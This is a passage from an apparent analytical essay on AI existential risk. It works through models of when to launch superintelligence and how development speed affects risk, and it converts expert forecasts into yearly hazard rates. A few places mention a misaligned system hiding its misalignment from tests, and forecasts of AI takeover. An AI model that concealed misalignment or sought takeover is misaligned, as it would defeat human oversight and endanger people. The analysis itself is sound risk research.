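When γ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, and people who are already fairly rich are close to it, so even infinite consumption would justify very little risk. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and with γ = 2 and 10% growth it raises the acceptable risk about sixfold.

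Greater concern for future generations lowers these figures if mortality stays the same, but raises them if mortality falls. When Jones greatly reduces the discount rate without the fall in mortality, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption drops to 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. With the fall in mortality, it rises above 90% in both cases, because the future people whom the planner now values more would also live longer. In a simpler version by Jones, the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

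Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. The models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer first. This omission greatly affects the high figures, which come from comparing adopting AI now with never having it. If a safer system could deliver the same medical advances ten years later, a 27% risk would be far too high to accept just to get them sooner.

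### What might raise or lower z for AI

Nobody seems to have measured z, for AI or for any other technology. If technology has always grown at about the same rate, we can't use history to separate the effect of speed from the effect of more advanced technology. AI progress has recently been speeding up, but AI capabilities have been rising at the same time. A good test would compare developers who crossed the same range of capability at different speeds. It would have to use accidents or near misses, because nobody would be left to make the comparison after an existential catastrophe.

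The most obvious reason to expect z to be above 1 is that faster development leaves less time for testing. Suppose that each month of testing removes a tenth of the hazard that a new system still carries. After six months, 53% of the original hazard remains, and after twelve months, 28%. Halving the testing time from twelve months to six nearly doubles the hazard of the step, which corresponds to a z close to 2. But if developers allow only two months, cutting that to one raises the remaining hazard from 81% to 90%, and z is only about 1.15. On these assumptions, speeding up adds the most risk when testing periods are still long, and a small slowdown would achieve little in an industry that barely tests.

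Safety work can raise or lower z. A safety team of fixed size has to divide its time among all the systems released in a year, so faster progress leaves less time for each. Other protections apply to everything at once, such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way by the same proportion, however many there are. Each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, however. For AI, a system that monitors all of a company's models for signs of misbehaviour would be more like the wastewater monitoring, and a detailed evaluation of one model would be more like the equipment.

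Shared protection can make speed safer even when z is above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner responds to faster progress by giving up more consumption for safety, and each sacrifice protects against every experiment then under way. Once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

z < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the values from their simulation, the limit is 5. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats all safety work as shared. It also assumes their ideal planner, so a limit of 5 is much too generous for companies competing with one another.

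The order of discoveries also affects the risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, treats draws from the urn as random but not independent, because one technology can change the danger of another. If people had found a defence against nuclear weapons before finding an easy way to make them, the easy method would not have been a black ball. The reply also quotes Bostrom's remark that the urn would be more realistic with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching into it. With so many people drawing, someone may draw a dangerous ball before others have turned an earlier discovery into a defence.

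*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses a race of this kind between firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms moves some of them from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. This risk is for the whole step rather than per year, so in this comparison the race behaves like a z above 1.

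Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom on arrival, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off.

The same increase in speed can therefore come with more danger or less, depending on what caused it, so no single value of z covers both cases. Because the model is theoretical, it gives a reason to worry about fragmented competition but not an estimate of how large the effect is. It also suggests that slowing firms down may not undo the damage from racing, since a rule that only delayed every new system might leave firms spending as little on safety as before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a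 cautious public developer can help in some circumstances by changing how firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

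## When to launch a system that may be catastrophic

Suppose that all the danger of superintelligence lies in the launch of the first superintelligent system. If the system is aligned, it protects humanity from every later danger, and if it is not, the launch is an existential catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe at launch, p, falls as safety research advances, which is a reason to wait. But the longer humanity waits, the more risk it accumulates from a background hazard, b, which includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else that an aligned system would have prevented.

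In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites Binder's (2021) minimal model of this trade-off, then builds a series of larger models with a different background hazard.

### Binder's rule

Success requires humanity to survive both the wait and the launch. If b is constant and the launch comes after t years, the chance of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate b. It raises the second at the proportional rate −p′ ÷ (1 − p), where p′ is the rate at which p changes, a negative number while safety research is making progress. People should therefore wait as long as the second rate is above b, and launch when the two are equal:

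−p′ ÷ (1 − p) = b

If safety research lowers p at a constant proportional rate k, then −p′ is kp, and the rule becomes

p = b ÷ (b + k)

A higher initial risk makes the wait longer but doesn't change the level of risk at which it should end. In the two cases below, p starts at 20% and k is 10% a year.

| Background hazard (b) | Best time to launch | Risk during the wait | Risk at launch | Chance of success | Chance of success if launched now |
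|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | After 30 years | 3.0% | 1.0% | 96% | 80% |
| 1% a year | After 8 years | 7.6% | 9.1% | 84% | 80% |

When b is 1%, the launch is about nine times as dangerous as another year of waiting. Someone who compared the launch only with one more year of waiting would keep postponing it, and after 30 years the chance of success would have fallen to 73%, lower than if people had launched at the start. The launch happens in an instant, so it has no useful hazard rate, but its cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − p), or 0.095 here. The wait adds 0.079, for a total H of 0.174 and a cumulative risk of 16%.

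A wrong estimate of b can lower the chance of success by several percentage points. If people wait 30 years because they think b is 0.1% when it is really 1%, their chance falls from 84% to 73%. If they make the opposite mistake and launch after 8 years when b is really 0.1%, it falls from 96% to 90%. The exact date matters much less. When b is 0.1%, launching ten years before or after the best moment lowers the chance by less than one percentage point.

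The wait should be longest when safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. With a background hazard (b) of 0.1% a year, people should wait 9 years if the rate of safety progress (k) is 50% a year, 30 years if it is 10% and 79 years if it is 1%. If k is below 0.4%, they should launch immediately. With no safety progress, they should launch at any risk short of certainty, because a constant background hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. If that hazard would fall without superintelligence, waiting can be much better than a very dangerous launch.

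The rule also gives different answers for different actors. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher b than humanity as a whole, so it would accept a more dangerous launch. Binder drew a worrying conclusion from this. Publishing a new safety technique might increase existential risk, by making a launch acceptable to such a government while it is still far too dangerous for humanity. (This requires that something would otherwise have prevented the launch. If the government would simply have waited until the risk reached its own threshold, the technique brings the launch forward without making it more dangerous.)

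### Launching now or never

Bostrom asks which launch date gives the people alive today the longest expected lives. For them, the main danger of waiting is dying of old age, disease or an accident, as about 170,000 people do every day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

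His simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

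(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97.1%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 98.6%.

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumption about longer lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also compares launching now only with never launching. Launching later may be better than either, even when the risk is far below 97%.

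### Waiting while people die

To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall by a constant percentage each year. He writes m0 for yearly mortality before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 for mortality after a successful one, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are

(1 − e^(−m0 t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p(t)) ÷ m1

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it, multiplied by 1,400 years. This total is highest when

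p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

Since m1 is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's rule with b set to 2.5% a year. The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's, and the last two columns follow from the two formulas.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch after a wait | Risk at launch by Binder's rule, b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% | 9% |
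| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% | 0.04% |

(For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the paper prints a wait of 14.3 years. A reader who recalculated the results in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that it should be about 31.4.)

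Bostrom then adds several refinements. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait falls to zero. Finally, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many. Allowing for this brings the wait to 1.1 years, with a risk at launch of 17.9%. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the wait is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is 20.6%.

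The best date also differs between people. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula above implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should accept a launch with a 48% risk, while someone who expects another sixty should wait until the risk is down to 13%. People who are sick or very poor also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

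### A pause after the system is ready

So far, the models have assumed that people could launch a superintelligent system today. In reality they first have to build one, and Bostrom calls the time until they can deploy it Phase 1. Safety researchers can then study only weaker predecessors, so he assumes that they lower the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Phase 2 is the time between having the system and deploying it at scale. Researchers can now examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems:

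- Phase 2a lasts 3.6 months, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- Phase 2b lasts a year, and the risk falls by 25%.
- Phase 2c lasts five years, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year.
- Phase 2d has no end, and the risk falls by 2% a year.

These figures are assumptions. Binder's rule explains why they lead to short pauses. Suppose a system is ready now and carries a 20% risk. Waiting is worthwhile while the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a good launch, kp ÷ (1 − p), exceeds the yearly hazard of waiting. At the start of 2a the gain is 30% a year, far above the 2.5% mortality. By the end of 2a the risk has fallen to 14%, and in 2b the gain declines from 4.7% to 3.4% a year. Research then slows and the gain drops to 0.6%, below the mortality rate, so the best time to launch is at the end of 2b, after 1.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model, with discounting and the other refinements,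 gives the same answer.

The next table gives his best pauses, counted from the start of Phase 2, assuming research lowers the risk by 5% a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. The initial risk is the risk at the start of Phase 1.

| Length of Phase 1 | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
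| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Pauses are mostly shorter after a long Phase 1 because researchers have already removed much of the risk. Many last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because progress in the model suddenly slows at those points. Real research would presumably slow more gradually, so the precise lengths mean little. More generally, a month of work just after the system is ready may achieve much more than a month several years earlier or later.

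Bostrom finds that if people can also shorten Phase 1, they often should. If Phase 1 would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to complete Phase 1 immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that the only harm from rushing Phase 1 is the lost research time. If haste also makes the system itself more dangerous, as it does when z is well above 1, the argument for speed is weaker.

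Someone also has to be able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, long enough for Phase 2a and a little of 2b. Governments could impose a longer pause, alone or by treaty. Bostrom warns that a government-imposed pause might drive development into secret or military projects, create a hardware overhang or become a permanent ban.

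### From a launch date to a launch policy

In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. When it becomes ready, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r. The tests can therefore distinguish a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

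The first test comes about two months into Phase 2a, when research has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Because the results matter so much, people should choose a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results, rather than fix a date in advance. If there is no Phase 1 and research lowers the risk by 5% a year in Phase 2c, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years when the system's true initial risk is 1%, 2.7 years when it is 20% and 8.9 years when it is 99%.

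Testing improves the expected outcome for living people in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but it doesn't always make the launch safer. In a scenario with a five-year Phase 1, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delays the launch by a year and a half. In one with no Phase 1, it raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results allow people to launch about two years sooner. Similarly, people in Jones's model respond to a safer AI by running it for longer.

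Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, which may be false if a misaligned system can hide its misalignment.

### Existential hazard in place of mortality

In Bostrom's models, the hazard of waiting is the ordinary mortality of people now alive. At 2.5% a year, it is 25 times a background existential hazard of 0.1%. But deaths from old age don't threaten humanity's survival, because new generations replace the people who die. Bostrom defers an analysis from the impersonal perspective, which would also count future generations, and notes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it "might never get done".

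The result depends heavily on the choice of hazard. The table below is again based on a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with an added background existential hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Launch after | Remaining life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,120 years | 81% |
| 11 years | 1,010 years | 93% |
| 30 years | 680 years | 96% |

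Launching on the best date for living people carries nearly five times the existential risk of launching on the safest date. If they waited 30 years, more than half of them would die before the launch. The middle row comes from a calculation by the reader who found the misprint. He assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found that they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. That modest sacrifice achieves most of the possible reduction in existential risk. When he assumed they would give up half, every wait he calculated was at least 28 years.

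The best length of a late pause can change just as much. In the example of a system that is ready now with a 20% risk, Bostrom's best pause is 1.3 years. With a background existential hazard of 0.1% a year and no other downside to waiting, the pause that minimises existential risk lasts about 33 years, most of them in the slow final phase, but it raises the chance of success only from 89% to 92%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the risk-minimising pause is 1.3 years, the same as Bostrom's. A short pause could therefore be best for humanity's survival too, but only if the background hazard is above about 0.6% a year, and his paper does not estimate that hazard.

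To find the launch date that minimises existential risk, one would have to remove the discounting from Bostrom's model as well as lower mortality. In one of his examples, a medical breakthrough reduces mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system is ready. The best pause is still 1.3 years, because the 3% discount rate is now the main reason not to wait. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it is 5.1 years.

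### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom considering only people alive today, although he counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI. He calls Bostrom's statement of this restriction a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer any criticism by saying that he only calculated what one moral perspective implies. Haggstrom fears that readers will still take Bostrom's paper as an argument for building superintelligence quickly, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which perspective to study first.

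Readers made much the same complaint in the forum discussion. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the perspective correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He had earlier written several papers from the impersonal perspective, and thought both kinds of work legitimate. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a less convincing one of the presentation, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting the claim to one moral perspective. A patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, whereas a failed launch would also prevent all future generations from existing.

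Haggstrom also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their actual preferences. Many people care about future generations, and he expects most would be appalled by a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before any launch, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a related objection by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, just as it can inform a patient. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours a later launch, but added that concern for their parents favours an earlier one. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

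Other readers doubted that superintelligence is the only way to a much longer life. One wanted Bostrom to estimate the chance that medicine will achieve this without superintelligence in the next few decades, instead of treating it as a variation on the main model. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it has been slow so far. Another reader pointed out that the models give everyone the longer life, although the benefits might go mainly to the rich. A third worried that the models omit outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

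The paper's best-known figure, the 97% threshold, drew a more formal objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A forum critic pointed out that the model then implies it is acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider a 97% chance of killing everybody worse, because in the first case the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants.

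Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. His later models include some of what it leaves out. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that certain death for 97% of people would be a very unequal outcome, which some people consider bad in itself.

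These replies give reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't answer the point about future generations, which applies to the later models too. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch for people alive today is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is 32%. If we count only the expected life-years of people alive today, that risk is as bad as the certain death of 32% of them, even though humanity would survive those deaths and might not survive the launch.

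## What published forecasts imply about hazard

The best time to launch a superintelligent system depends heavily on the background existential hazard, which Bostrom's paper leaves open. Published forecasts are the obvious source for an estimate, but nearly all of them give a total probability for some period rather than a rate. A forecast p for a period of T years implies an average hazard rate of H/T, where H = −ln(1 − p).

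Ord discussed his estimate of a one in six risk over the century from 2020 in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. It implies a cumulative hazard H of 0.182, or 0.18% a year if spread evenly. He put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. All other risks then come to about 0.08% a year, well below the 0.6% at which Bostrom's short pause would also be the safest pause for humanity.

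Spreading the risk evenly is a convention, and probably misleading here. Trammell points out that Ord's figure is not the current hazard rate, because most of the risk comes from developments that Ord expects later in the century. For illustration, Trammell supposes that the current rate is 1% per century, or 0.01% a year, mostly from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles. On that assumption, the average rate for the century is 18 times the current rate.

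The yearly rate for AI depends just as much on timing. Ord's one in ten comes to 0.1% a year if the risk is spread over a century, but about 1% a year if it all falls within one decade. Ord also started from a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive this century. If the whole risk depends on that arrival, the risk given arrival is one in five, or a hazard rate of 2.2% a year over a single decade. The same forecast is therefore compatible with yearly rates that differ by a factor of about 20.

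### Forecasts for several dates

Forecasts for more than one date give some information about when the risk occurs. In 2022, for example, a group of AI experts put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.0111 and 0.0305. The difference, 0.0194, accumulates over the 50 years between 2050 and 2100, so the average hazard in that period is 0.039% a year.

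Those experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts and half were "superforecasters", who have a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar reports that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 and a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

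In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about catastrophes of the same size (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Panellists considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the yearly rates they imply, treating each forecast period as ending at the close of the named year.

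| Forecasters and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts 2022, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts 2022, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters 2022, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
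| Experts 2026, catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.046% | 0.02% |
| Experts 2026, catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

For the 2022 experts, the yearly rate of extinction is highest between 2031 and 2050, yet 64% of the cumulative hazard falls after 2050, because that period is two and a half times as long. The superforecasters' rate is still rising after 2050, and 92% of their cumulative hazard falls in that half-century. (These rates are rough. They come from subtracting one group median from another, and perhaps no single forecaster held that combination of views.)

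Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The AI experts who did this best put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. However, there were only five people in that group, and those who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers may not be much better at forecasting AI.

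In the 2026 survey, the forecast risk under rapid progress is about 12 times that under slow progress up to 2030, and five times up to 2050 or 2100. The gap remains in 2100 even though AI that advances slowly until 2030 can still become very powerful later. If slow progress only delayed the same danger, the delay would have to be about 65 years to explain the 2100 figures. Some experts may think that slow progress now makes superhuman AI unlikely this century. But in their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. In terms of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function, both groups seem to expect z to be above 1.

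Much higher percentages often refer to different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, more than ten times the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' figure covered only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, which a takeover might not do, and Samotsvety's figure assumed that no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the two groups disagree about the risk.

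### The date of arrival and the danger on arrival

A forecast of catastrophe by a given date combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then with the danger it poses once it has arrived. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore give very different forecasts if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive.

Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar lists beside the tournament results, separated the chance that the relevant kind of AI arrives from the risk if it does. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that building such AI would become possible and affordable by then at 65%. The risk given arrival is therefore about 8%.

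The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent arrival dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance in 2065 or earlier. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives the overall chance of arrival by each date. The last column also assumes a 20% danger on arrival, the figure implied by Ord's estimates.

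| Date | Chance that AGI has arrived | Risk by that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 4% |
| 2050 | 40% | 8% |
| 2065 | 60% | 12% |
| 2100 | 80% | 16% |

Moving every arrival date back by 11 years would halve the risk by 2050, from 8% to 4%, even though AGI would be just as dangerous when it arrived. The risk by 2050 would also fall, to about 6.5%, if the danger began four years after AGI. Four years is the median estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* for how long AI will take to go from doing 90% of knowledge work to surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields.

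Individual forecasters change their predicted dates for AGI quite often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Any estimate of "risk by 2030" based on their dates would have fallen and then risen, even if neither had changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

Asking people to assume that AI has reached some level removes this problem. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and 10 superforecasters predicted social effects under several hypothetical scenarios. A survey after the 2022 tournament had already asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070.

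| | AI extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

If both groups assume that AGI is developed, the gap between their forecasts narrows from ninefold to sixfold. The groups therefore disagree partly about when AGI will arrive, but mostly about how dangerous it would be.

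The experts and superforecasters also seem to disagree about when the danger comes. Given AGI by 2070, about 85% of the experts' cumulative hazard up to 2200 falls before 2100, which fits a dangerous transition. For the superforecasters, two thirds of the hazard falls after 2100, which is more like a lasting state risk. I put limited weight on this comparison because the later survey asked about extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1% in the main tournament, so their answer may include much risk from causes other than AI.

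### Forecasts that start from a capability level

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, as *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out. This gives an H of 0.62, an average of 6.2% a year. If such AI arrived at the start of 2035, the risk from those ten years would be 46% by 2045. If it arrived at the start of 2045, the risk before 2050 would be only about 27%, and if it arrived in 2055, none of the ten-year risk would fall before 2050.

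AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of Christiano's 46%, which is less than half. Another 9 points are for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 are for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and are precise to only about half a significant figure.

Christiano also divided the takeover risk by stage, with a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over. He gave another 7% to cases where those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover follows later. Since the first stage passes without a takeover in 85% of cases, the risk in the second is 7 ÷ 85, or about 8%. The cumulative hazards are 0.16 and 0.09, so on his estimates nearly two thirds of the takeover hazard comes from the systems that humans build.

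One reader objected to sorting all futures into good ones and irreversibly bad ones, because an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then change his mind or lose power. Such a future would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe as defined here, and the world would face the remaining hazard again after it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates earlier from later risks at the point where people can hand safety work over to AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he puts the chance that AIs would manage the later risks above 90% if the handover starts well and they have a small lead over rivals, perhaps a month. He reasons that sufficiently aligned and wise AIs would make their successors more aligned and wiser, but this process may never start if the first AIs fall short. He is fairly confident that such self-correction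 is possible, but unsure how hard it is to achieve.

In an earlier and very rough calculation, Greenblatt assumed that a company spends 5% of its resources on safety and never slows down. He put the risk up to the handover at about 25% if the company directs that effort well, and the risk afterwards at about 20%. These risks correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.29 and 0.22. If the first stage takes five years and the second six months, which is close to what he had in mind, the hazard rates are about 6% and 45% a year. The later stage has nearly eight times the hazard rate but contributes less to the total.

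The total risk also depends on how much effort people make to reduce it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts takeover risk at 7% if strong international cooperation allows a slow, controlled takeoff with ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. The cumulative hazard is 19 times as high in the second case. So even in one forecaster's estimates, the risk at a given capability level is not fixed.

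### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Each conversion so far has treated the hazard rate as known. Suppose instead that the rate is constant but equally likely to be 0 or 4% a year. The average is 2%, and a known rate of 2% would give a 25-year risk of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. With the uncertain rate, the risk is half of 1 − e^(−1), or 31.6%. It is lower because all the risk falls in the 4% case, where the catastrophe can still happen only once. Over a century the difference is larger, with a risk of 49% for the uncertain rate and 86% for the known one.

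Survival lowers the expected hazard, as in the mixture of safe and dangerous worlds from the time-of-perils discussion. After 25 years without a catastrophe, the chance of living in a dangerous world falls from 50% to 27%, and the expected hazard falls from 2% to about 1.1% a year.

This effect alone could explain why the rate falls in the 2026 experts' forecasts for rapid progress. Suppose there is a 13% chance that the hazard is a constant 2% a year and an 87% chance that it is zero. The risk is then 1.1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, almost exactly the experts' medians. Someone who expects defences to improve could give the same three numbers, so the medians don't show which view the experts hold.

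In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord makes a similar distinction for climate change. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk itself. Separately, scientists narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated risk because it showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along.

The long-term risk from a deployed AI system depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty involved. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. If every month carries the same independent 5% chance, the five-year risk is 95%. If the 5% is instead the chance that the system has a fatal flaw that would show itself within the first month, the five-year risk is still 5%.

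Uncertainty can also make the risks at different stages correlated. If alignment is equally likely to be easy, with no risk at either of two stages, or hard, with a 40% risk at each, then each stage looks 20% risky in advance. Treating the risks as independent gives a total of 36%, but the true total is 32%, because surviving the first stage is evidence that alignment is easy and lowers the estimated risk at the second to 15%. Hazards still add across stages if each figure is the risk given survival up to that point, as the 8% for Christiano's second stage is.

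*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that there is little empirical evidence for estimating catastrophic AI risk, and recommends tools that don't require a single probability. One simple option is to give the range. In the example with a hazard of 0 or 4%, the 25-year risk is either zero or 63%, which is more informative than the 31.6% average alone.

### What survival so far shows

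Humanity's survival in the six years since Ord published his estimate is weak evidence against it, because nearly everyone expected humanity to survive. At a constant risk of 0.18% a year, the chance of surviving those six years was 99%.

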